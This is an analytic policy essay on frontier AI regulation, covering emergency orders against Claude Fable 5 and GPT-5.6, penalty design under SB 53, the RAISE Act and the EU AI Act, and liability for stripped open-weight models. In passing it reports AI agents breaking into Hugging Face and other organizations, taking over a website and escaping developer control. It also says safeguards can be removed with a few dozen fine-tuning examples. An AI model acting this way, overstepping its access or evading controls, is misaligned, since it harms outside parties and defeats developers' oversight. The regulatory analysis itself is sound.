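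The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial, and some evidence points the other way. Days before the order, officials had apparently approved Fable 5. They negotiated with Anthropic almost daily and lifted the order within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI to restrict a release that same month. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Officials may have had a security concern and pursued it more readily because of the quarrel. That would fit the evidence better than pure retaliation, but outsiders cannot test this without the government's technical findings.

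### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

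| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the government intervened | Export-control letter | Request to the developer |
| When | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Who could use the model at first | No customers after the shutdown | A small group of partners |
| Time until officials allowed broad access | 18 days | 12 days |
| Published standard for the decision | None | None |

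Reviewing the release did nothing to prevent a GPT-5.6 model's break-in at Hugging Face that July.

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for and discussed it with the leading developers at the White House. It had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller laboratories objected (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026), and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for refusal or the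 way to challenge a decision.

Since then the administration has relied more on the companies' own controls. On September 29, six companies signed an accord promising internal monitoring of their models, outside audits and reviews by an independent board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October a White House task force began a 120-day study of how the government should handle AI and commissioned a report on risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control over models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

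On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held the board committee's first review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31 and release the grid model on January 1 without breaking its pledge to hire one.

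### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. No law requires OpenAI to ask permission before releasing a model, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration can therefore influence what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. The center worries that a president could use this power to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

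The government's main answer is that the framework is voluntary, as the June order states. On the text alone, the export controls don't contradict that order, though the center considers them a stark contradiction of it. The order's disclaimer covers only what the section on the framework authorizes, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. So Commerce could impose an export license without violating the order, if export law allowed it. But the same reading makes the disclaimer a weak protection for developers, because officials could still use a different power to reach a similar result.

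Defenders can also say, as Sacks did, that the controls were a last resort, and the quick withdrawal is consistent with that. The accord doesn't require companies to wait for approval.

The evidence for a de facto license is strong for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, since officials controlled who could use both. It is weaker for later models, because the framework is secret and the public commitments are mostly about companies checking themselves. A release against the government's wishes would help show whether developers need its permission in practice, but OpenAI complied and Anthropic settled. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

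### Speed, precision and review in an emergency order

The letter took effect within hours, faster than any ordinary licensing procedure could, and that speed is valuable when a model may be dangerous. If a delay costs the developer $10 million a month, as in the earlier licensing example, an 18-day suspension costs it $6 million. Assuming that the grid model's expected harm is $500 million and that suspending a dangerous model leads to a fix, the suspension is worthwhile if the model has more than a 1.2% chance of being as dangerous as the grid model. A six-month suspension would cost $60 million, which raises the threshold to 12%. Losses to customers would raise both thresholds. Officials can still reasonably act on weak evidence at first, but they should need better evidence to continue a suspension.

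The order was fast but imprecise, because it sorted users by nationality although the danger was hacking. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Instead, the shutdown cut off defenders everywhere, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own software could also lose service, even if all their staff were American (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). An order to block the reported technique would have targeted the problem more directly, and Anthropic's eventual fix blocked it.

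The aviation procedure, an immediate suspension followed by a quick appeal to a separate board, would still let the regulator act quickly and would correct many of the other problems. A statute could also require the regulator to give the developer the technical evidence within a few days. The order could expire unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. These rules would make it harder to present a quarrel as an emergency, though they wouldn't eliminate political motives.

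An emergency order after release would help little if the developer had already published the weights. Commerce could stop the use of Fable 5 with a letter to Anthropic because Anthropic ran the servers. If Anthropic had posted the weights on June 9, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. Export rules also exclude much published material. Emergency orders after release therefore fall hardest on developers that keep control of their models, and give them a small reason to prefer open weights. For an open-weight model, the government would have to step in before release, as it did with GPT-5.6.

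## Setting fines that deter

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened penalties for disobedience, and any other rule about releases needs something similar behind it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the punishment and the chance of receiving it. On this reasoning, a fine deters a company if

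*F × p ≥ G*

where *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance that the company has to pay it, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation.

Suppose the grid model's developer has promised to test every model against simulated substations, and skipping the test would save it $50 million. If the developer has a 50% chance of paying a fine for skipping the test, the fine must be at least $100 million to deter it.

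A company's chance of paying a fine is usually lower than its chance of being caught. If outsiders discover 60% of skipped tests, the attorney general sues in half of those cases, and the state wins 80% of its suits, the company pays only 24% of the time. The fine would then have to be about $208 million to deter it. Doubling the chance of a penalty halves the fine needed, so a legislature can also improve deterrence by paying for more investigators.

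If a company has an even chance of being fined, a $1 million fine costs it $500,000 on average, or 1% of what it saves by skipping the test. If the maximum fine is instead 3% of turnover, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, or $300 million on average at the same odds. The $600 million fine would cancel out the average saving even if the chance of paying it were only 1 in 12.

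A fine capped at a percentage of revenue deters smaller companies much less. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, a 3% cap is $30 million, which is less than the saving even if the penalty were certain. If the chance of a penalty is 50%, the company needs at least $3.3 billion in revenue before the maximum fine deters it. Regulators and courts also seldom impose the maximum, so a drafter should set the maximum well above the figure the formula gives.

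A legislature that isn't sure the test is always worth its cost can base the fine on the expected harm from skipping it rather than on the company's gain. If skipping the test leaves $500 million of expected harm and the company has an even chance of being caught, the fine would be $1 billion, and the company would skip the test only if that saved it more than $500 million. But somebody then has to estimate the harm, which is as hard here as it is for punitive damages. If the legislature wants every developer to run the test, it needs to know only what the test costs.

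### What the four laws punish

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois law | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office for disclosure filings | Attorney general, with a state agency for disclosure filings | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
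| What counts as a violation | A missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | The same four | The same four, plus a missed outside audit | A breach of the act's duties, a failure to provide information or access, or a failure to take a measure the Commission requests |
| Daily fines | None stated | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Same as New York | No daily rate, but duration affects the fine |
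| Whether it punishes an unsafe release | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes, if the developer failed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The penalties in the three state laws mostly concern publishing and reporting, judging by the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of them. Suppose the developer tests the grid model, finds that it can black out a city, publishes an accurate summary of the result and releases the model anyway. The developer has broken none of the three laws if its framework allows releases at that level of risk.

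The duty to follow the framework comes closest to a penalty for unsafe release, but the developer decides what to promise in it. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as danger thresholds. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York wording makes a vague framework harder to defend, though a detailed one can still allow a lot of risk.

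Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines what counts as one violation. A prosecutor could count each missing document, each model or perhaps each day, and a court would have to decide. Reaching the $100 million in the example would take 100 violations at the maximum fine in California, and 34 in New York if every one after the first counted as a later violation. A statute could avoid the dispute by making each untested model a separate violation.

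New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for not filing it comes to $365,000 a year, about what a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* copies this arrangement and usefully adds a penalty for developers that fail to get an independent audit of their compliance.

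The EU's rules are broader because the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks themselves. A developer that released the grid model without adequate safeguards could therefore owe a fine even if it had published everything accurately. *Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and requires it to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

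### How the American maximums shrank

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had larger penalties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

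Unlike a fine based on turnover, a fine based on training cost can be large for a company that has spent heavily but sold little. But it is smaller for a developer that trains efficiently. If a company learned to train the grid model for a tenth of the cost, its maximum fine would also fall to a tenth, although the model would be just as dangerous.

Legislators later cut the fines in both California and New York. Amendments lowered SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50. The 2026 amendment cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the prohibition.

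The table compares these maximums with the $50 million the company saves by skipping the test, assuming the company has $20 billion in revenue and the model's training used $500 million of computing power.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Amount | Average cost at even odds | Chance of paying at which it deters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | Never |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Never |
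| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | $15 million | Never |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | $25 million | 100% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | $75 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $300 million | 8% |

Even the fines New York's legislature first approved would have been too small. When Illinois enacted its law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning step, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

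The state maximums make more sense for paperwork violations. Publishing a transparency report costs a large developer very little, so a $1 million fine can easily exceed what the developer would save by not publishing one. But the same maximum applies to breaches of the safety framework, which can save a developer far more. A legislature could keep the low maximum for late documents and set a much higher one for skipped tests and missing safeguards.

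### The enforcement record to December 2026

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not fined any developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York's penalties don't start until January 1, 2027. Illinois's disclosure requirement takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the state appears not to have collected a penalty under it.

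In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it can be to prove a breach when the company wrote the rule and can explain afterwards what it meant.

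California's November suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted as a violation each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents, the maximum penalty would be about $200,000. The changes the state wants the court to order would matter far more to OpenAI than that penalty.

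The EU's inquiries have gone further, under a law written for AI. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but they don't apply until August 2027 to models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

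These are not yet formal cases. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

The companies' best defense may be that the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that a developer of models already on sale must also control risks in its internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act requires this. A legislature that wants to fine companies for escapes during testing should say so in the statute, because the Commission may otherwise spend years litigating whether its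 rules apply. The Commission has an easier case if a company answers its questions falsely, since that is a separate ground for a fine.

### When a company treats the fine as a price

People can come to see a fine as the price of permission. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centers where some parents collected their children late. Six centers introduced a small fine for lateness. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and stayed at the higher level after the centers dropped the fine. Apparently, the parents had felt some obligation to the teachers, but the fine made them see lateness as something they could buy for a small fee.

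Unlike a parent, an AI company was probably already counting financial costs before there was a fine. But a safety team that wants to delay a release may lose the argument if the company's lawyers can show that the worst outcome is a $1 million penalty.

Evidence from other industries suggests that bad publicity costs a company little beyond its legal penalties when the victims are strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations added little. Companies that cheat their own customers or investors tend to lose far more, because those people can stop doing business with them. The residents of a blacked-out city mostly aren't the developer's customers, so supporters of modest fines can't count on bad publicity to add much to the penalty.

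An official finding that the developer broke its own framework may still be worth having. The blackout victims could use it as evidence of negligence, and an insurer could raise the developer's premium. These effects are stronger if the state publishes its findings instead of settling quietly.

Racing for market share weakens fines further, because a company can gain much more from a violation than it saves by skipping the test. Suppose that releasing the grid model two months before a rival would win customers worth $2 billion. If the company had a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be $4 billion, or 20% of its revenue, to deter the release. The AI Act's maximum would be only $600 million. The EU allows fines of up to 20% of turnover for repeated breaches of its Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms.

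A company can profit from a release immediately but may not have to pay the fine for years. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the period, up to ten years in total, and court proceedings can extend it further. If a company discounts future money at 15% a year, a $600 million fine paid after four years is equivalent to paying about $343 million on the day of the release. A startup that expects either to dominate the market or to fail may discount the fine much more heavily, since it could easily afford the fine if it succeeded and wouldn't exist to pay it if it failed.

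A fine large enough to deter every developer would also relieve some of this pressure, because each developer loses less by waiting for its test results if its rivals have to wait too.

### Finding out about violations

Regulators depend on developers for most of what they know. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a German website weeks before the public did. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Both deadlines are short enough, but they help only if the company reports honestly and the event counts as an incident.

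The Hugging Face break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Of the four kinds the law recognizes, two require death or injury, one requires catastrophic harm, and the last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unless the agents' conduct met that last test, OpenAI would have had no duty under SB 53 to report a break-in at another company. The Great American AI Act draft didn't require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out deceptive models. A better definition would cover both deceptive models and incidents that cause no actual harm, so that the state hears about near misses.

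Heavier fines can make companies less willing to report their own violations. In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell showed how a state can avoid this by charging less to those who come forward. Suppose a company saves $50 million by skipping the test. If it conceals the violation, it has a one-in-four chance of paying a $240 million fine, for an average cost of $60 million. If it would pay $55 million after reporting itself, it does better by reporting, and skipping the test loses money either way. The three state laws let the attorney general seek a smaller penalty for a less severe violation, but none guarantees a discount for self-reporting.

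Employees are the other main source of information about violations. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, but it doesn't reward them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. No single penalty under SB 53 could meet that threshold. At the SEC's rates, an employee whose report led to a $600 million fine would receive at least $60 million, which might well persuade them to risk their career in AI. A small maximum fine therefore also limits the reward a state can offer the people most likely to know about violations.

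### Daily fines and orders to withdraw a model

The Great American AI Act draft would have treated each day of a violation as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. Daily fines suit a continuing failure, such as a missing document or an untested model that stays on sale, because the company can stop the fines by complying. In the example, a $1 million daily fine reaches $100 million after 100 days. A company that expected to be caught and stopped within a month would still save money by skipping the test.

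The daily fine also has to exceed what the company earns by continuing the violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If the grid model brings in a fifth of that, a fine of $1 million a day takes only roughly 9% of the model's sales. A statute could tie the daily fine to the model's own revenue. The fine should also accrue from the day the violation began, since one that starts only after official notice gives a company no reason to come forward earlier.

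An order to withdraw the model stops both the danger and the income. If the model brings in $11 million a day, ten days off the market would cost the developer $110 million in sales. A 50% chance of such an order would therefore mean an expected loss of $55 million, enough to deter the developer from skipping the $50 million test. A company in a race would have more to lose, because its customers may move to a rival and not return.

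Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. In urgent cases, the implementing act lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have found what looks like a breach. A fine takes much longer, since the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

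The penalty clauses of the three state laws don't mention withdrawal. An attorney general may be able to get a court order under other laws, as California is trying to do against OpenAI, but a frontier AI statute that expressly authorized such an order would be quicker to use. The Great American AI Act draft would have let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions.

Withdrawing a model also harms customers who did nothing wrong, as the shutdown of Fable 5 did, so it is a poor response to a late report. An EU order covers only the EU market, so a developer could comply there and still sell the model everywhere else.

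### Holding executives personally liable

Executives decide whether to release a model, but shareholders pay the company's fine. A chief executive who owns 1% of the company bears only $1 million of a $100 million fine, and may gain more than that in bonuses and prestige from an early release. The main penalty clauses of all four laws apply to the developer as a company, so they would not fine an executive who ordered staff to skip the substation test.

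Prosecutors in other industries can convict senior executives, though usually after a disaster. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Prosecutors argued that Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, had considered it cheaper to pay safety fines than to follow the rules. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the more serious charges. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum for the conspiracy charge.

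Prison can deter an executive even when the harm is too large for the company to pay for, as with the blackout. The main difficulty is proof, because the chief executive of a large company may never have heard that a particular test didn't happen.

Since 2002, American securities law has dealt with this by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Someone who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify, before each release, that the company ran every test its framework promised and told the regulator the results. That executive could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned the substation test, and would have good reason to ask about it.

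Certification does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the 2002 law, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Severe personal penalties may also discourage careful people from taking the job, or make them refuse releases that would do more good than harm. A drafter can limit these effects by reserving prison for knowingly false certificates and punishing carelessness with personal fines.

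Companies often reimburse executives for fines or insure them against fines, which would shift the cost back to shareholders. The statute should forbid both. It should also let executives rely on an honest written report from the safety team in their defense, so that requesting and keeping one is their safest choice.

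## Assigning responsibility for modified open-weight models

A fine or an executive's certificate applies to the company that released a model. If the weights are open, other people may change the model several times before it causes harm, so a legislature also has to decide who is responsible for the version that caused the harm.

Suppose the grid model's developer publishes the weights on a hosting site. The model refuses to help with attacks on substations, but someone using a pseudonym trains it to stop refusing and posts the altered copy. A startup then sells access to that copy as an unrestricted coding assistant, and one of its customers uses it to black out the city.

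| | How it could have prevented the blackout | Can victims find it? | Can it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original developer | Test a copy without safeguards, and keep the weights private | Yes | Up to $50 billion |
| Hosting site | Remove the altered copy once it knew of the danger | Yes | Probably only a small part |
| Modifier | Leave the safeguards in place | Often not | Almost never |
| Startup | Screen requests and suspend the customer | Usually | Up to $20 million |
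| Attacker | Not attack | Sometimes | Almost never |

The startup was best placed to stop this attack, because it could read the customer's requests, but it can pay for almost none of the damage. Of the parties that could have prevented the blackout, only the developer is easy to find and has substantial assets. Hacker and Holweg also argue, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, that one company can build in safeguards at the source more cheaply than a thousand companies can add them later. There may also be no startup to sue, since attackers can download the original weights and strip the safeguards themselves.

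How much the victims recover depends on how the law divides the damages. Suppose a court awards $1 billion and finds the attacker 60% responsible, the startup 25% and the developer 15%, but the attacker can pay nothing and the startup can pay only $20 million. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, the victims would get $150 million from the developer and $20 million from the startup. Where the law makes each defendant liable for the whole sum, the developer would pay the remaining $980 million.

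### The AI Act's exemption for open-weight models

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so the hosting site doesn't take over these duties.

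According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

To qualify as free and open-source, a model's developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. Licenses that allow only research or require large companies to get separate permission don't meet these conditions. Meta's Llama 3.2 license excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024). On the Commission's reading, Llama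 3.2 would not count as free and open-source, even though almost anyone could download it.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. If training the grid model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks whether or not it published the weights. Below that level, the exemption removes only paperwork, but the startup would have learned about the model's known limitations from some of it.

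### Why the one-third test misses stripped safeguards

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the Commission, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the grid model, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

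The guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute in many large language models:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. If the grid model has 400 billion parameters, each token of further training takes about 2.4 trillion operations. The table assumes that the modifier goes through the data once and that each example is 1,000 tokens long.

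| Modification | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing refusals with 100 examples | 100,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 42 million |
| Teaching attacks on substations with 10,000 examples | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 420,000 |
| Adapting the model to a new language | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4% |
| Reaching the threshold | 4.2 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |

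The harmless language project uses a million times as much computing as removing the refusals. An attacker may need fewer than a hundred examples. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training, and calls the result a "regulatory blind spot".

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model. That is a sensible way to treat large and small models alike, but the threshold measures how much computing the modifier used, and removing a safeguard takes very little. The test also does not cover changes that need no training, such as giving the model new standing instructions or access to a library of attack code.

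If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fallback threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps the grid model's training compute secret could therefore lower the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider.

Hacker and Holweg describe a second trigger in the Commission's consultation document, which would have applied when the original training and the modification together first exceeded 10²⁵ operations. The Commission left it out of the final guidelines. Someone could now take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, add 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider under the one-third test.

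The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission could argue that stripping safeguards significantly changes systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But it says in its own FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A startup fined for a modification that used less compute would have a good argument that it had relied on the FAQ.

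The European Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the new risks created by large modifications. This implies that the developer should foresee the risks of smaller modifications, so the grid model's developer ought to cover stripped copies in its own risk assessment. The startup wouldn't have this duty, and if the original model was below the systemic-risk class, neither would the developer.

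The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems fill only part of this gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system. A utility that used the altered model to help run substations could become such a provider, but a startup selling a coding assistant probably wouldn't. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), some of the main high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

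Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute test but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if either test showed a substantial change, and removing refusals by altering the weights would usually count. The weakness is that modifiers would carry out the review themselves, so an honest small company would pay for one while a pseudonymous modifier would ignore the requirement.

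A legislature could instead list the changes that make someone a provider, such as removing refusals for named dangers or training a model on attacks against infrastructure. Some modifiers would argue about whether their change was on the list. But as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, there is no objective threshold at which an altered model becomes a new one, so any rule will involve a policy choice. Checking a modified model can also take little computing, since *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit took minutes to hours for the kind of fine-tuning it studied.

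### Product liability for free and modified models

The Product Liability Directive's exemption for non-commercial free software would normally cover a university that posts a model for anyone to use. It would not cover a company that charges for its weights, or one that requires personal data in exchange, unless the company used the data only for purposes such as security. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid cloud service is harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines list what counts as charging for a model, but they apply only to the AI Act, so courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers such a company.

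The exemption protects the supplier of the free software, not a business that builds on it. If the startup had based its product on a university's model, the victims could sue the startup for a defect in that model but couldn't use the directive against the university.

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part it didn't change. The pseudonymous modifier, who charged nothing, probably isn't a manufacturer. The startup could be one even without changing the weights, because the directive also covers companies that put their own name on a product.

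A modification is "substantial" if it meets the threshold set by product-safety law or, where there is no threshold, if it creates or increases a hazard in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment. Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's definition instead, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for companies. But if courts also adopted the one-third compute test, stripping the safeguards would no longer make anyone a manufacturer, so the hazard test is better for the blackout victims.

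The hazard test is also flawed because it can discourage developers from writing down the risks they foresee. If a developer's risk assessment predicted that people would strip the safeguards, the developer has a weaker case for passing responsibility to the modifier. A statute can remove this incentive by basing responsibility on what a competent developer would have foreseen.

The developer would also argue that its model was safe when released. The victims could reply that a safeguard anyone can remove with a hundred examples was defective from the start. American plaintiffs can make a similar argument. In *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan* (1995), an Ohio appeals court wrote that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse "can be a design defect".

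### Testing which version caused the harm

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing responsibility by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original produces it too, the original developer would be liable, and both would be if both contributed. Open weights make this comparison easier because the victims' experts can download the original.

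The method works well when the modifier introduced the fault, for example by training a chatbot on records that taught it to discriminate. It is misleading for the grid model. Suppose the original completes an attack on a simulated substation in 2% of attempts, because it usually refuses, and the altered copy succeeds in 60%. The comparison suggests that the modifier caused nearly all the danger. But if the original succeeds in 55% of attempts after experts remove its refusals without teaching it anything new, most of the ability came from the developer.

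Courts should therefore require a third test, on a copy of the original model without its safeguards. This copy would be similar to the malicious one that OpenAI trained before it published gpt-oss, so a careful developer would already have the test result. Hacker and Holweg's view is compatible with this test, because they accept that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations.

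### How far the original developer should be liable

The strictest proposals would make developers pay for harm from misuse of their weights even if they were careful. The Future of Life Institute's model bill comes close to this. The best argument for such a rule is that developers can't recall published weights, so the law has to influence the decision to publish, and strict liability does so even for careful developers.

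Strict liability can also stop releases that do more good than harm. A developer that gives its model away is especially likely to hold back, because it receives very little of the benefit. Gomes adds that restricting open models can push users toward informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. Much of Gomes's evidence for this concerns smuggled chips, so it is only suggestive for model weights.

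Others would hold the developer liable only if the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were poor. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposes any exemption for open models and wants developers to be liable for negligence and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A rule based on fault gives developers a reason to test their models and protects those that test properly. Courts already know how to apply such a rule.

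Nobody yet knows how to make good safeguards for open weights. According to Gomes, AISI found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove existing safeguards. If a court compared the developer with its competitors, it might find that the developer had done as well as anyone could, and the victims would recover nothing. If the court instead held all removable safeguards inadequate, the result would be close to strict liability. The statute should therefore define reasonable care in terms of the decision to publish. The developer would have to test a copy with the safeguards removed, and would be careless if it published a model much more dangerous than those already available.

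A third approach would shield most open-weight developers from liability and reduce the protection as the risk rises. The AI Act's exemption works this way, although it concerns regulatory duties, not damages. The argument for a shield is strongest for small developers. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could ruin a hobbyist or university laboratory that had released a harmless model.

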